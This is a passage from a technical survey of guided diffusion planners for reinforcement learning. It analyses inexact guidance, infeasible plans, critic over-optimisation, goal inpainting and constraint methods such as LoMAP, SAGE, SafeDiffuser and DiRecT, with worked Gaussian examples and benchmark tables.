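For ω above 1, the goal is usually to sample from p(τ) p(y | τ)^ω. The theorem of Lu and colleagues applies again, with ω log p(y | τ⁰) in place of βJ. The exact guide is log E[p(y | τ⁰)^ω | τⁱ], but the sampler uses ω log E[p(y | τ⁰) | τⁱ]. As before, it multiplies the logarithm by ω when it should raise the likelihood to the power ω inside the expectation. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, describe it as known that classifier-free guidance samples the wrong distribution, and they link this error to corrupted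 samples and mode collapse, the loss of variety in the output.

A Gaussian example proves the mismatch. Let a plan be a number x with prior N(0,1), let the label y be x plus standard Gaussian noise, and condition on y = 0. The conditional distribution is N(0,½), and at ω = 3 the intended distribution has variance ¼. With infinitely many noise levels, one can solve the sampler's equations exactly. A sampler that adds no fresh noise ends with variance ⅛, and one that adds fresh noise at each step ends with about 0.19. Both variances are too small, and they differ, which could not happen if the guided scores came from noising a single distribution.

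For target returns the problem is starker. If a plan fully determines its return, p(y | τ⁰) is either 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. The intended distribution is then the same for every positive ω, yet the sampler pushes three times as hard at ω = 3 as at ω = 1. Any benefit from a larger ω would have to come from making up for an imperfect network. (Returns are often less certain than this, for example when they include rewards earned after the plan ends.)

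Lu and colleagues list a locomotion average of 81.8 for Decision Diffuser and 75.3 for Diffuser. The gap does not show that classifier-free guidance is the better way to steer, because the two planners also differ in how they obtain actions.

### Correcting the samples with weighted particles

An inexact guide can still produce the right distribution if the sampler keeps track of its errors. Sequential Monte Carlo does this by denoising many plans in parallel, called particles. After each denoising step, a particle's weight changes by the factor

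exp(gᵢ₋₁(τⁱ⁻¹) − gᵢ(τⁱ)) × p(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ) / q(τⁱ⁻¹ | τⁱ)

Here g is any approximate guide that equals βJ on clean plans, p is the unguided denoising step and q is the step the sampler took. The sampler periodically copies high-weight particles and drops low-weight ones. Over a full run the intermediate values of g cancel, leaving exp(βJ(τ⁰)) and a correction for the difference between q and p. A poor guide therefore makes the method inefficient, but with enough particles the result still approaches the tilted distribution. Twisted diffusion sampling and Feynman–Kac steering both belong to this family.

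The main difficulty is the number of particles needed. Kim and colleagues note that copying some particles and dropping others tends to leave near-duplicates of a few early ones, which reduces variety and can make even the best final sample worse. According to *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), such methods generally need prohibitively many particles and steps, and earlier work has shown that sampling from a tilted distribution is computationally intractable even for simple rewards. A controller that replans at every time step has little time for so much computation, which is a good reason to accept inexact guidance.

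### Methods that change the target or the input

Huang and colleagues give up on the tilted distribution and solve a control problem instead. They start from a flow model, which carries noise to data along smooth deterministic paths, and add a push u to its motion at each moment. The best push minimizes

∫ ‖u‖²/(2λ) dt − r(x₁)

where r(x₁) is the reward of the finished sample and λ sets how cheap pushing is. They approximate the solution greedily, by following the gradient of the reward that the sample would receive if guidance stopped now. This requires predicting the end of the path, and a flow map, a network that jumps along the path in a single evaluation, makes the prediction cheap. If a single crude step replaces the flow map, the result is diffusion posterior sampling. On this view, posterior sampling approximates a control problem and was never a good approximation to tilting.

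Huang and colleagues also call λ an inverse temperature, but the same λ gives quite different results under each scheme. They derive formulas for Gaussian data and the reward −(x − a)². When λ = 1 and the data have unit variance and a mean one unit from the target a, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.33 and an average reward of −0.44. Exact control gives 0.058 and −0.12, and the greedy method gives 0.002 and −0.004. The greedy method has the highest average reward but loses nearly all variety. Stopping guidance partway through restores some of it, and for each λ, some stopping time gives the greedy method the same variance as exact control.

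Kim and colleagues go further with best-of-N guidance, which runs N particles, estimates the clean version of each in one step, and pulls the other particles toward the estimate with the highest reward. They prove that this is the limit of a sampling-based estimate of the exact guide as β goes to infinity, so the basic method has no temperature to set. A softer version uses a weighted average of the estimates, which reintroduces β. On image generation, best-of-N guidance came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with sequential Monte Carlo and ordinary best-of-N selection.

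In internal guidance, McDonald and Bartlett change the point at which they evaluate the denoiser instead of adding a gradient. Suppose the log weight is linear in the plan, so that the tilt is exp(⟨v, τ⁰⟩) for some fixed vector v. Multiplying the Gaussian noising density by this factor has the same effect as moving its centre, so the tilted denoiser at τⁱ equals the ordinary denoiser at τⁱ + (σᵢ²/cᵢ)v. For rewards that take only two values, they append the reward to the data as an extra coordinate, which makes the tilt linear again. The shifted inputs can lie far from the network's training inputs, so they randomly rescale the training data to cover them. This rescaling relies on every entry in the data being −1 or 1. They tested the method on a 12-dimensional model from physics, Sudoku puzzles and images of handwritten digits. Robot trajectories are continuous, so the rescaling does not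 carry over to them directly.

### What α controls in Diffuser

The α values that Janner and colleagues chose for Diffuser are hard to reconcile with α as a temperature. They set α a thousand times lower for Hopper with medium-expert data than with the other two datasets. Reward units, which would change the appropriate β, cannot explain this difference because the reward function is the same in all three datasets. When they shortened the plan from 32 steps to 4 in the HalfCheetah tasks, they had to lower α from the usual 0.1 to 0.001. The best β can also vary with the quality of the data and of the return predictor, so these settings do not prove that the sampler is inexact, but they do show that we can infer little from α alone about how strongly a planner is optimizing.

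Near zero, α behaves like β. The mean-return guide is exact to first order there, so with an accurate network and enough noise levels, raising α from zero increases expected return at the rate Var(J), just as raising β does. Beyond that range, there is no longer a guarantee that raising α won't lower expected return. With J = −(x − a)², for instance, line 8 of Diffuser's algorithm turns the distance μ − a into (1 − 2αΣⁱ)(μ − a) before adding noise. If αΣⁱ is greater than 1, the plan ends up further from the target than it started, and a larger α moves it further still. α sets how strongly the sampler steers at each step, and the value above which more steering stops helping has to be found by trial for each dataset and plan length.

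## Infeasible plans and errors in the value estimate

When guidance is too strong, a planner can produce plans that get high value estimates from the critic but earn little reward when the controller executes them. This can happen for three reasons. The plan may contain a transition that the environment cannot produce, such as a step through a wall. The critic may overestimate the value of a feasible plan. Or the plan may depend on a lucky outcome that the controller cannot bring about.

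### Telling the failures apart

A simulator that can start from any state makes the diagnosis straightforward. For each planned state, you can run the planned action from that state a few times and see whether the planned next state ever occurs. If every transition passes, you can add up the true rewards along the planned states and actions and compare the sum with the prediction. If this matches too, you can run the planned actions many times from the starting state and compare the average return with the plan's.

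| Failure | Can the planned transitions happen? | Is the predicted return right for this plan? | Do the actions earn it on average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible plan | No | Meaningless | No |
| Critic error | Yes | No | No |
| Reliance on luck | Yes | Yes | No |

A plan can also be both infeasible and overvalued. A critic never trains on infeasible plans, so its ratings of them are arbitrary, and some will be high. In offline reinforcement learning, the planner has no simulator for checking feasibility, so it must estimate it from the recorded data.

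### How steering leaves the training data

At each noise level, the denoiser trains only on noisy versions of recorded trajectories. A 32-step HalfCheetah plan has 736 entries, with 17 for the state and 6 for the action at each step. If the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of σᵢ = 0.1, the noise vector has a length of about 0.1 × √736 ≈ 2.7, but its typical size in any single direction is 0.1.

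A guidance step of length 0.5, though small compared with 2.7, moves the plan five standard deviations away from anything in training if it points in a direction in which the recorded trajectories do not vary. For example, it might shift a position without the velocity that would cause the shift. The denoiser then has to extrapolate, and may pull the plan back or make it worse. The next denoising step starts from the result and can correct less of it, because less noise remains.

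Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, call this drift manifold deviation. The manifold is the thin region of the space of all possible arrays that contains realistic trajectories. They attribute the drift to inexact guidance of noisy plans, and give a proof that for any non-constant return there is a noisy plan where the guide's error is at least of order √d, with d the number of entries. This claim is too general, because the mean-return guide is exact for a Gaussian prior with J = x and stays exact however many independent entries one adds to the plan. The support for their diagnosis therefore comes from experiments.

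### The restoration gap

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, used the diffusion model itself to detect infeasible plans. They add noise to a finished plan, denoise it again and measure how far the result is from the original:

gap(τ) = E‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖

The average is over draws of the noise ε. The idea behind this restoration gap is that the model can rebuild a feasible plan from familiar pieces but tends to turn a plan that crosses a wall into a different one. In the large D4RL maze, wall-crossing plans had larger gaps than normal ones, and plans with larger gaps performed worse.

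Lee and colleagues also prove that a threshold on the gap can keep both false alarms and misses rare, but the proof makes a strong assumption. It requires the score to be longer for every infeasible plan than for any feasible one, by roughly 4√d/σ when d is large, yet on plans noised in the usual way the whole score is typically no longer than about √d/σ. The detector works best with a perturbation of 0.9 on a scale where 1 is pure noise. Little of the plan survives this, so a feasible but unusual plan may also come back changed.

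To steer with the gap, they train a gap predictor G, a network that estimates the restoration gap from a noisy plan. Its training data are plans that the diffusion model generated under return guidance. The sampler then follows the combined gradient

∇J − κ∇G

where κ sets how much a small gap matters relative to a high return. This second network has errors of its own, which the sampler can exploit. In the large maze, performance fell as Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget. They countered this with a regularizer based on an attribution map, which shows how much each transition contributes to the predicted gap. The regularizer penalizes abrupt changes along the map, because a bad plan should owe its large gap to a run of transitions and not to a single one. All four positive strengths they tried worked better than none.

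| Task | Diffuser | Gap guidance | With regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, fixed goal | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Medium maze, fixed goal | 129.8 | 131.8 | 132.1 |
| Stacking blocks as high as possible | 53.3 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Stacking blocks in a given order | 44.3 | 53.0 | 56.7 |
| Locomotion average | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

The locomotion gain depends heavily on which Diffuser scores are used as the baseline. The largest part of the gain comes from Hopper with medium data, where gap guidance scores 82.5 and Diffuser is listed at 58.5. Lee and Choi list Diffuser at 74.3 on the same task and 77.5 on average, which would cut the average gain from 5.9 points to 3.7. The maze and block-stacking results are stronger evidence for gap guidance.

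### Projecting plans back toward the data

Local Manifold Approximation and Projection, or LoMAP, needs no extra network. After each guided step, it makes a one-step estimate of the clean plan and finds the recorded trajectories most similar to it. It adds noise to these neighbours to bring them to the current noise level, then uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary, keeping enough of them to explain 99 percent of the variance. If these directions are the columns of a matrix U, the correction is

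τ ← UUᵀτ

which removes the part of the plan that lies outside them.

Lee and Choi sampled plans between random pairs of start and goal in the large maze, counting a pair as a failure if any of its plans crossed a wall. With 10 plans per pair, Diffuser failed on 50 percent of pairs and LoMAP on 35 percent. With 30 plans, the figures were 66 and 38 percent. Inaccurate reward guidance cannot be the only cause of infeasible plans, because the planners had only a start and a goal to satisfy and the trained model still produced some.

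LoMAP's failure rate hardly rises with the number of plans, which suggests that its remaining failures are concentrated in the same third of pairs. One possible reason is that a linear subspace contains averages of the neighbours. If some neighbours pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the projection does not rule out a plan that goes straight through it.

On all nine locomotion datasets, LoMAP reduced the squared error between each planned next state and the one the true dynamics would produce, by between 8 and 39 percent. The average score rose from 77.5 to 82.8, with two fifths of the total gain coming from Hopper with medium data. In AntMaze the score rose from 13.3 to 34.2. It rose from 55.3 to 86.7 for a hierarchical planner, in which one diffusion model proposes subgoals and another plans the short stretches between them. Subgoals inside walls had been a common cause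 of failure for the hierarchical planner.

### Gating actions by prediction error

Infeasible plans are also a problem for best-of-N selection. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, March 2026) proposes SAGE, a filter for this case that changes neither the diffusion model nor the critic.

SAGE trains two networks on the recorded data. The first, an encoder that turns states into vectors, learns by predicting the vectors of future states from a partly masked window of earlier states. The second predicts the next vector from the current vector and action. At each decision, the planner samples 50 plans, and SAGE computes each plan's energy E, which is the second network's average prediction error over the plan's first 10 transitions. It drops the 20% of plans with the highest energy and chooses the remaining plan with the highest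 J − 0.1E.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the energy responds to impossible transitions by shuffling the actions within short stretches of recorded trajectories. The energy jumped inside those stretches, and a randomly chosen corrupted step had a higher energy than a randomly chosen clean one 94 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the domain. In a separate maze test with 500 candidate plans, the critic alone sometimes selected plans that crossed walls, and the filter suppressed them.

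| Domain | Critic alone | With SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 82.9 | 84.4 |
| Kitchen | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| AntMaze | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| Maze2D | 161.6 | 163.1 |

The gains are modest, and the one in Maze2D is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They are still informative because both columns use the same generator and critic, and every task uses the same settings. Removing some infeasible candidates helped a strong planner and increased computing time by 6.8 percent.

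### Steering toward the critic's mistakes

A feasibility filter does not help when the critic overrates a feasible plan. Suppose the learned guide is Ĵ = J + e, where J is the true return and e the error, and suppose the sampler is exact. The average overestimate in the sampled plans then changes with β at the rate

dE[e]/dβ = Cov(e, Ĵ) = Var(e) + Cov(e, J)

If the errors are independent of the true return, the last term is zero, and the overestimate grows with β even when the errors average to zero over the recorded data. This happens because steering favors trajectories with high Ĵ, whether the true return or the error makes it high. The true return changes with β at the rate Cov(J, Ĵ), which can become negative.

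Take a plan of two independent standard Gaussian numbers, x and y, with a true return of x − ½y². The critic has learned x + ½y − ½. It is right on average under the prior, and its correlation with the true return there is 0.73, but it misses the harm that an extreme y does. The tilted distribution is a Gaussian centred on x = β and y = β/2, which gives

| β | Predicted return | Achieved return |
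|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

The achieved return peaks at β = 4. By β = 8 it is no better than without steering, even though the predicted return is higher than at any smaller β.

A direct test would raise the guidance scale on a trained planner and record both the estimated and the achieved return. Such measurements are hard to find for diffusion planners. Agrawal and colleagues measured a similar gap between returns, but for a separate dynamics model. Lee and colleagues varied the planning budget instead, and the 500-candidate test of SAGE gave the critic a large pool to choose from. Together, these results make exploitation of learned guides credible as a general problem, but they don't show at what guidance scale it starts to harm a planner like Diffuser.

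Errors in a guide can also weaken its steering. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic, 2025) describes image classifiers that become almost certain of the class while the image is still half noise. The classifier's gradient then vanishes, and the remaining steps are nearly unguided.

### Short windows and advantage guides

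A guide can score the generated window correctly and still favor a worse plan, because the task continues after the window ends. Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues argue in *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that guides based on summed rewards become short-sighted when the window is short. In their example, a reward guide scores one path higher because it earns more within a three-step window, even though the other path leads to a reward of 10 just after the window.

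To fix this, they guide by the advantage A(s, a), the expected long-run return of taking an action minus the expected return of the state under the current policy. In the example, measured against the best action, the first action of the tempting path has an advantage of −7 and all other steps have 0. Weighting trajectories by the exponential of their summed advantages therefore gives the better path e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of the tempting one.

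They tested this on online learning, where the diffusion model generates practice data for a policy and never chooses actions itself. The final returns, with their reported errors, were:

| Guide | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of advantage | 4865 ± 157 | 3329 ± 39 | 3794 ± 165 |
| Sigmoid of advantage | 4642 ± 163 | 3268 ± 25 | 3845 ± 362 |
| Summed reward | 4188 ± 490 | 3354 ± 25 | 3778 ± 295 |

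The advantage guides scored clearly higher only on HalfCheetah. On Hopper the reward guide scored highest, and on Walker the differences are far smaller than the errors. The argument is sound for a guide that sums only the rewards inside the window. A return predictor trained on returns to the end of each recorded episode would also count rewards after the window, but it would estimate the returns that the recorded controllers obtained, which may be lower than a better controller could achieve.

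Accounting for rewards beyond the planning window also means relying more on a learned value estimate. Foffano and colleagues note that the exponential guide is more vulnerable to overestimates than the sigmoid guide. The sigmoid guide multiplies each advantage gradient by 1/(1 + e^A), where A is the estimated advantage, so an advantage of 5 reduces the gradient to less than one percent of its full size. However, the sigmoid guide had a lower return on HalfCheetah.

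### Plans that count on luck

Suppose a controller can take a safe action that pays 0.6, or a gamble that pays 1 or 0 with equal chance. The recordings contain both actions equally often. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. With β = 5, the reward-tilted distribution is

| Trajectory | Prior | exp(5J) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 20.1 | 10.04 | 0.212 |
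| Gamble and win | 0.25 | 148.4 | 37.10 | 0.783 |
| Gamble and lose | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

The sampler picks the gamble about 79 percent of the time, and in the sampled plans the gamble wins 99 percent of the time. The plans have an average return of 0.91. When the controller executes their first actions, the environment draws a new outcome, and the average return is 0.52, compared with 0.55 without steering. The mistake is that tilting reweights both the action and the outcome, but the controller chooses only the action. The mistake occurs even though every plan is feasible, the returns are correct and the sampler is exact.

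Lowering β helps, and below about 0.82 the sampler chooses the safe action more often than the gamble. As β grows, the probability of gambling approaches 1. A better remedy is to average over the outcomes before taking the exponential. At β = 5, the weights are then exp(3) for the safe action and exp(2.5) for the gamble, so the sampler gambles 38 percent of the time. A return predictor trained with squared error does this averaging automatically if the plan ends before the outcome. If the plan includes the outcome, the predictor can give wins and losses different values, and the problem returns.

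An advantage guide also averages over outcomes. In this example the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05, and multiplying them by β = 5 again gives 38 percent. In longer tasks, some bias toward lucky outcomes remains. Foffano and colleagues prove that sampling with the exponential guide is equivalent to following an improved policy and then reweighting each trajectory by a factor for every state it visits. The factor is the average of e^A over the original policy's actions in that state. Since advantages average to zero in every state, the factor is 1 where all actions are equally good and larger where they differ. The sampled trajectories therefore reach states where the choice of action matters a lot more often than the environment would allow.

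Comparing plans with recorded data can reveal reliance on luck without a simulator. In the example, the gamble leads to a win half the time in the recordings but 99 percent of the time in the steered plans. A restoration gap may not reveal this, because winning is a familiar outcome. SAGE's energy would penalize the gamble, since no single prediction matches both outcomes, but it would penalize a worthwhile gamble in the same way. The locomotion benchmarks provide little evidence about reliance on luck, because their simulator computes the next state deterministically from the current state and action.

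### How far the prior protects against exploitation

The trajectory prior does limit these failures when steering is mild. Let B be a set of bad plans, such as the infeasible ones, and suppose that the guide rates none of them more than m above the prior's average plan. For an exact sampler, the definition of the tilted distribution and Jensen's inequality give

p_β(B) ≤ p(B) exp(βm)

If the bad plans have a prior probability of one in ten thousand and m = 2, their tilted probability is at most 0.0007 at β = 1 and 0.04 at β = 3. At β = 5 the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. A more accurate diffusion model lowers p(B), and a critic that is less optimistic about unfamiliar plans lowers m. Lowering m has more effect when steering is strong, because β multiplies m in the exponent.

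The bound also shows when the prior does not help. If p(B) is not small before steering, as in the mazes where unsteered plans already cross walls, even weak steering leaves many bad plans. Feasible plans that the critic overrates may also be common in the recordings. In the gambling example, the prior correctly gives the winning trajectory a quarter of its weight, and this makes the gamble attractive. An inexact sampler can also produce plans to which the prior gives no weight.

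Stronger protection lowers performance once it starts to exclude good plans. Lee and Choi acknowledge that keeping plans close to the recorded data may prevent useful new behaviour. They also found that maze plans followed fewer routes with gap guidance. In the SAGE experiments, filtering out too many candidates discarded high-value plans, and checking 20 or more transitions instead of 10 could lower scores. A heavy energy penalty also led SAGE to choose plans that were easy to predict over plans with high returns.

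## Planning by fixing the start and the goal

Some tasks specify where the controller has to end up but don't reward how it gets there. A trajectory diffusion model can plan for these tasks without a guide. The planner writes the current state into the first column of the array and the goal into the last, and the model fills in the columns between them. This is called inpainting, a term borrowed from image restoration, where the intact pixels stay fixed and the model generates the missing ones.

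### Conditioning on a goal

Janner and colleagues treat inpainting as another choice of the function h that multiplies the trajectory prior. For a goal g at the last time step T, h is a Dirac delta, which is zero for every plan that misses g and infinite for plans that end there. Multiplying and normalizing gives an ordinary conditional distribution:

p(τ | s_T = g) = p(τ) δ(s_T − g) / p(s_T = g)

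All densities here are conditional on starting from the current state. The denominator is the prior density of ending at g after T steps.

Diffuser samples from this distribution using the replacement method. It fills the array with noise, then denoises the whole array by one level as if there were no goal, which also changes the first and last states. It then overwrites those two states with the required values and continues with the next level. Line 10 of the guided planning algorithm already overwrites the start state, so inpainting a goal only requires overwriting one more column.

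Unlike reward guidance, inpainting has no strength setting, because the delta is either zero or infinite and leaves nothing for an α or a β to scale. It also doesn't rank the plans that reach the goal, so the prior alone determines their relative probabilities. The goal's column fixes the arrival time, so a plan with far more steps than the trip needs must still fill the extra steps.

### Diffuser's maze results

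Janner and colleagues tested inpainting in the D4RL mazes, where the only reward is 1 at the goal and reaching it can take hundreds of steps. The goal stayed the same in one version of the test and changed every episode in the other. With a fixed goal, the strongest baseline that learned without a dynamics model was implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that trains a critic without rating actions absent from the data.

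| Maze | Diffuser, one goal | IQL, one goal | Diffuser, changing goals | IQL, changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 113.9 | 47.4 | 128.9 | 24.8 |
| Medium | 121.5 | 34.9 | 127.2 | 12.1 |
| Large | 123.0 | 58.6 | 132.1 | 13.9 |
| Average | 119.5 | 47.0 | 129.4 | 16.9 |

Diffuser needed no retraining for the changing goals, because a new goal only changes the values in the last column. For IQL, Janner and colleagues trained a multi-goal version with hindsight relabeling, which treats states that a recorded trajectory reached as if they had been its goals. IQL's average score still fell by about two thirds.

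The controller followed each sampled trajectory open loop, that is, without replanning. High scores under this condition suggest that most plans were close to feasible over their full length. The test suits Diffuser, though, because the recordings show a controller travelling between random locations, which makes trips like those in the test common in the prior. Diffuser also receives the goal as an input, whereas IQL must learn from a single distant reward which early moves were useful. On the locomotion tasks, which have no goal state to fill in, the two methods were almost level, with 77.5 for Diffuser and 77.0 for IQL.

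### Why overwriting is not exact conditioning

A random walk with two steps is small enough to compare the replacement method with the right answer. The position starts at 0 and each step adds an independent standard Gaussian number. Suppose the goal is to be at 10 after the second step. The density of a path with midpoint s₁ is then proportional to

exp(−s₁²/2 − (10 − s₁)²/2) = exp(−(s₁ − 5)² − 25)

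so the midpoint has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5.

If a diffusion model has learned this walk perfectly and its sampler uses infinitely many noise levels, the midpoint can be calculated by solving the sampler's equations. When the sampler overwrites the endpoint with the clean value 10 at every level, as Janner and colleagues describe, the midpoint has a mean of about 4.5 and a variance of about 0.58. Image and video models usually overwrite with a noisy copy of the known values, cᵢg + σᵢε, to match the noise in the rest of the array. That works worse in this example. The mean midpoint is about 3.5, so on average the plan covers about 3.5 units in its first step and 6.5 in its second.

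The error arises because the denoiser treats the overwritten entry like any other noisy number. At a high noise level, a noisy 10 is weak evidence about where the walk ends, so the denoiser barely moves the midpoint toward it. Nothing in the denoiser's input indicates that the goal is exact, and by the time the noise is low, little of the sampling process remains to correct the midpoint.

Trippe, Yim and colleagues (2022) analysed the version with noisy copies in *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem*, where they aimed to build a protein around a fixed fragment. They proved that the KL divergence between exact conditioning and replacement, over all noise levels, is a sum of one term per level. Each term measures how much the next denoising step would change if it took the clean fixed values into account. The sum does not go to zero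 as the model improves. They also use a Gaussian example to argue that the error can be large when the fixed and free parts are strongly correlated, as neighbouring states in a plan are. The error was visible in *Video Diffusion Models* (2022), where the generated frames looked good in isolation but often did not fit the given frames.

Training the network on trajectories with clean start and goal states and noise everywhere else can avoid the problem. The network then learns the conditional denoiser directly, so overwriting with clean values is correct. However, this requires deciding before training which entries may be fixed.

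### Three corrections

*RePaint* (2022) keeps the trained model and repeats the work at each noise level. After denoising and overwriting, the sampler adds one step of noise to the entire array, returns to the previous level and tries again, U times in all. Each round lets the free entries adapt to the fixed ones. (The algorithm printed in *RePaint* scales the noise in the known part by its variance; *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) has the correct square root.)

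*Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025), a survey, explains that repetition helps because one replacement step is a single iteration of a Gibbs sampler. This method redraws one group of variables at a time given the others, and it normally needs many iterations to converge. In the random walk, unlimited repeats at every level bring the midpoint to the correct mean of 5 and variance of 0.5. However, repeats add many steps. *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions* (2026) counts 961 denoising and re-noising steps for a common setting that would take 200 without repeats.

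Trippe and colleagues' own remedy, SMCDiff, is a sequential Monte Carlo method with K particles. Before each denoising step, it weights every particle by the probability that the model gives to the next, slightly cleaner version of the fixed part, then copies or drops particles according to their weights. This resampling is the only difference from replacement, and it makes the samples exact as K grows, provided that the model is perfect. *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) argues that this condition rarely holds in practice. Its twisted diffusion sampler also corrects for the guide's errors and does not need a perfect model.

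*Video Diffusion Models* introduced reconstruction guidance, which steers sampling with a gradient instead of particles. At each noise level, the model predicts the clean plan, including its endpoint ĝ, and the sampler shifts the free entries to reduce w‖g − ĝ‖². For Gaussian data such as the random walk, this is exact if w is inversely proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the endpoint. In general it is an approximation, and it requires choosing a guidance strength w, which inpainting does not. *Video Interpolation with Diffusion Models* (2024) used it to generate the video between a given first and last frame. With w = 1 the frames were not consistent over time, and even the best weight gave worse results than a model of the same size trained with both frames as inputs.

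### A goal out of reach

A more serious weakness is that even an exact sampler returns a path to the goal without warning when such a path is extremely unlikely. In the random walk, reaching the goal at 10 requires two steps of about five standard deviations each, which the walk would practically never take. Drawing more plans and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem, because the midpoint has a variance of 0.5 however far away the goal is.

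The missing information is in the denominator p(s_T = g), which normalization divides out and the sampler never computes. The density at 10 is e⁻²⁵ times the density at 0, the most likely endpoint. Unsteered walks end at least 10 from the start about 1.5 times in a trillion. If the environment allowed no step longer than 3, the goal would be impossible to reach and the conditional distribution would not exist. A trained network would still fill in the array.

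A planner could therefore estimate the density of the goal and, if the density is too low, refuse to act or ask for a new goal. The crudest method is to sample plans without a goal and check where they end. If none of 1,000 plans ends near g, the probability of ending there is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. That result is enough to justify a warning, but it can't distinguish a rare goal from an impossible one.

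SMCDiff's weights allow a finer estimate. One can average them over the particles at each noise level, multiply the averages together, and divide the product by the density of the noise added to the fixed part. The result estimates the goal's density under the model. Trippe and colleagues use the weights only to select particles. It is an open question whether the estimate would be reliable for a trained planner. The training data contains nothing near an unreachable goal, so the network's densities there may be far off.

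The threshold should be set relative to the densities of endpoints from the recordings, because a density depends on the units of the state. A low density can mean that the trip is impossible in the environment, that the recorded controllers never attempted it, or that the plan is too short. With 100 steps instead of two, the walk's endpoint has a variance of 100, and the log density at the goal of 10 is only half a nat below the peak. The planner could therefore try longer plans before it gives up. A high density concerns only the endpoint, so the path to the goal can still cross a wall. Detecting that requires a feasibility check on the transitions.

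### Constraints along the whole path

Overwriting the start and goal is a simple case of projection, which replaces a plan with the nearest one that satisfies a constraint. Overwriting guarantees only the endpoints. Several methods extend projection to constraints on every state, such as keeping clear of an obstacle that was absent from the training data.

*Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto, 2024) presents a method that projects the entire sample onto the allowed set after every update. This guarantees a feasible result if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A speed limit defines a convex set, but the free space around an obstacle is not convex, since a line between two free points can pass through the obstacle. The evidence for obstacles is therefore experimental. On two maps with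 new obstacles, a single sample was free of collisions every time, compared with 77.1 and 53.3 percent of the time for a diffusion planner without projection. Projecting only once, at the end, did not improve on the unconstrained model.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, correct the direction of each denoising step instead. They describe the safe states by a function b that is zero or positive where a state x is safe. If v is the rate at which denoising moves the state, they require

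∇b(x) · v + κb(x) ≥ 0

where κ is a positive constant. (Their theorem also covers nonlinear versions of the last term.) An unsafe state must move toward safety, and a safe one may approach the boundary only ever more slowly. Control engineers call b a control barrier function and usually apply the condition as a robot moves. Here it applies across noise levels, and a small optimization finds the v closest to the one the model proposed.

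Xiao and colleagues state that the finished plan satisfies the constraint "with almost probability 1". This claim assumes that b is known and differentiable and that there are enough small denoising steps. With the linear condition above, they prove that a violation shrinks exponentially, though it need not reach zero. In their maze experiments, the reported violations were below one millionth, compared with 0.98 for Diffuser on the simpler constraint. The average score fell from 1.02 to between 0.76 and 0.81, although it varied widely between runs. States can also get stuck against an obstacle while the plan is still noisy. Two variants address this by relaxing the constraint at first and tightening it as the noise falls.

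Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, argue that both methods constrain the wrong object, since a noisy plan has no need to avoid obstacles. At each level DiRecT takes an ordinary denoising step, predicts the clean plan τ̂ and finds a nearby plan τ* that satisfies the constraints. It then moves the noisy plan by the difference, scaled to the current noise level:

τⁱ⁻¹ ← τⁱ⁻¹ + cᵢ₋₁(τ* − τ̂)

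At the last level it returns τ* itself. This plan is guaranteed to be feasible if the last optimization problem has a feasible solution and the solver finds it. Projecting an unguided plan at the end would give the same guarantee, so the corrections at earlier levels are worthwhile only if they produce better plans.

With this condition, a solver can also sometimes show that no valid path exists, which inpainting cannot do. For example, if the random walk had a maximum step of 3, a solver could prove that no two-step path goes from 0 to 10. With obstacles, however, a solver may fail to find a path even when one exists.

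Giaretta and colleagues compared the methods in a large maze with added obstacles. They counted a run as safe only if the simulated ball, not just the planned path, avoided every collision.

| Method | Safe runs, broad obstacles | Safe runs, narrow obstacles | Score, broad | Score, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| SafeDiffuser | 4% | 0% | 1.19 | 0.74 |
| Projected diffusion | 22% | 78% | 1.12 | 0.16 |
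| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 1.50 | 1.62 |

SafeDiffuser's theorem covers only the discrete states of the plan, so its low figures do not contradict it. A ball can hit an obstacle between two safe states, or drift away from a plan its dynamics cannot follow. To limit this drift, Giaretta and colleagues added a constraint based on approximate linear dynamics fitted to the training data. They also added it to the competing methods, so the baselines differ from their original versions. DiRecT took 18 seconds per plan with the broad obstacles and 98 with the narrow ones, compared with about 0.3 for Diffuser. On a simpler task with a robot arm, it took 0.7 seconds and was safe in all 100 runs.

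Even DiRecT's plans led to collisions in 3 to 6 percent of the maze runs. Guaranteeing that the executed motion is safe would require an accurate model of the dynamics and a controller that corrects deviations. Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) move toward this in *D-SafeMPC* by combining barrier functions with a model predictive controller that refines the trajectory at every denoising step. They report better safety and success rates than earlier methods in simulations of a robot arm with moving obstacles, and they tested the method on a physical arm.

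## Combining several objectives, constraints and skills

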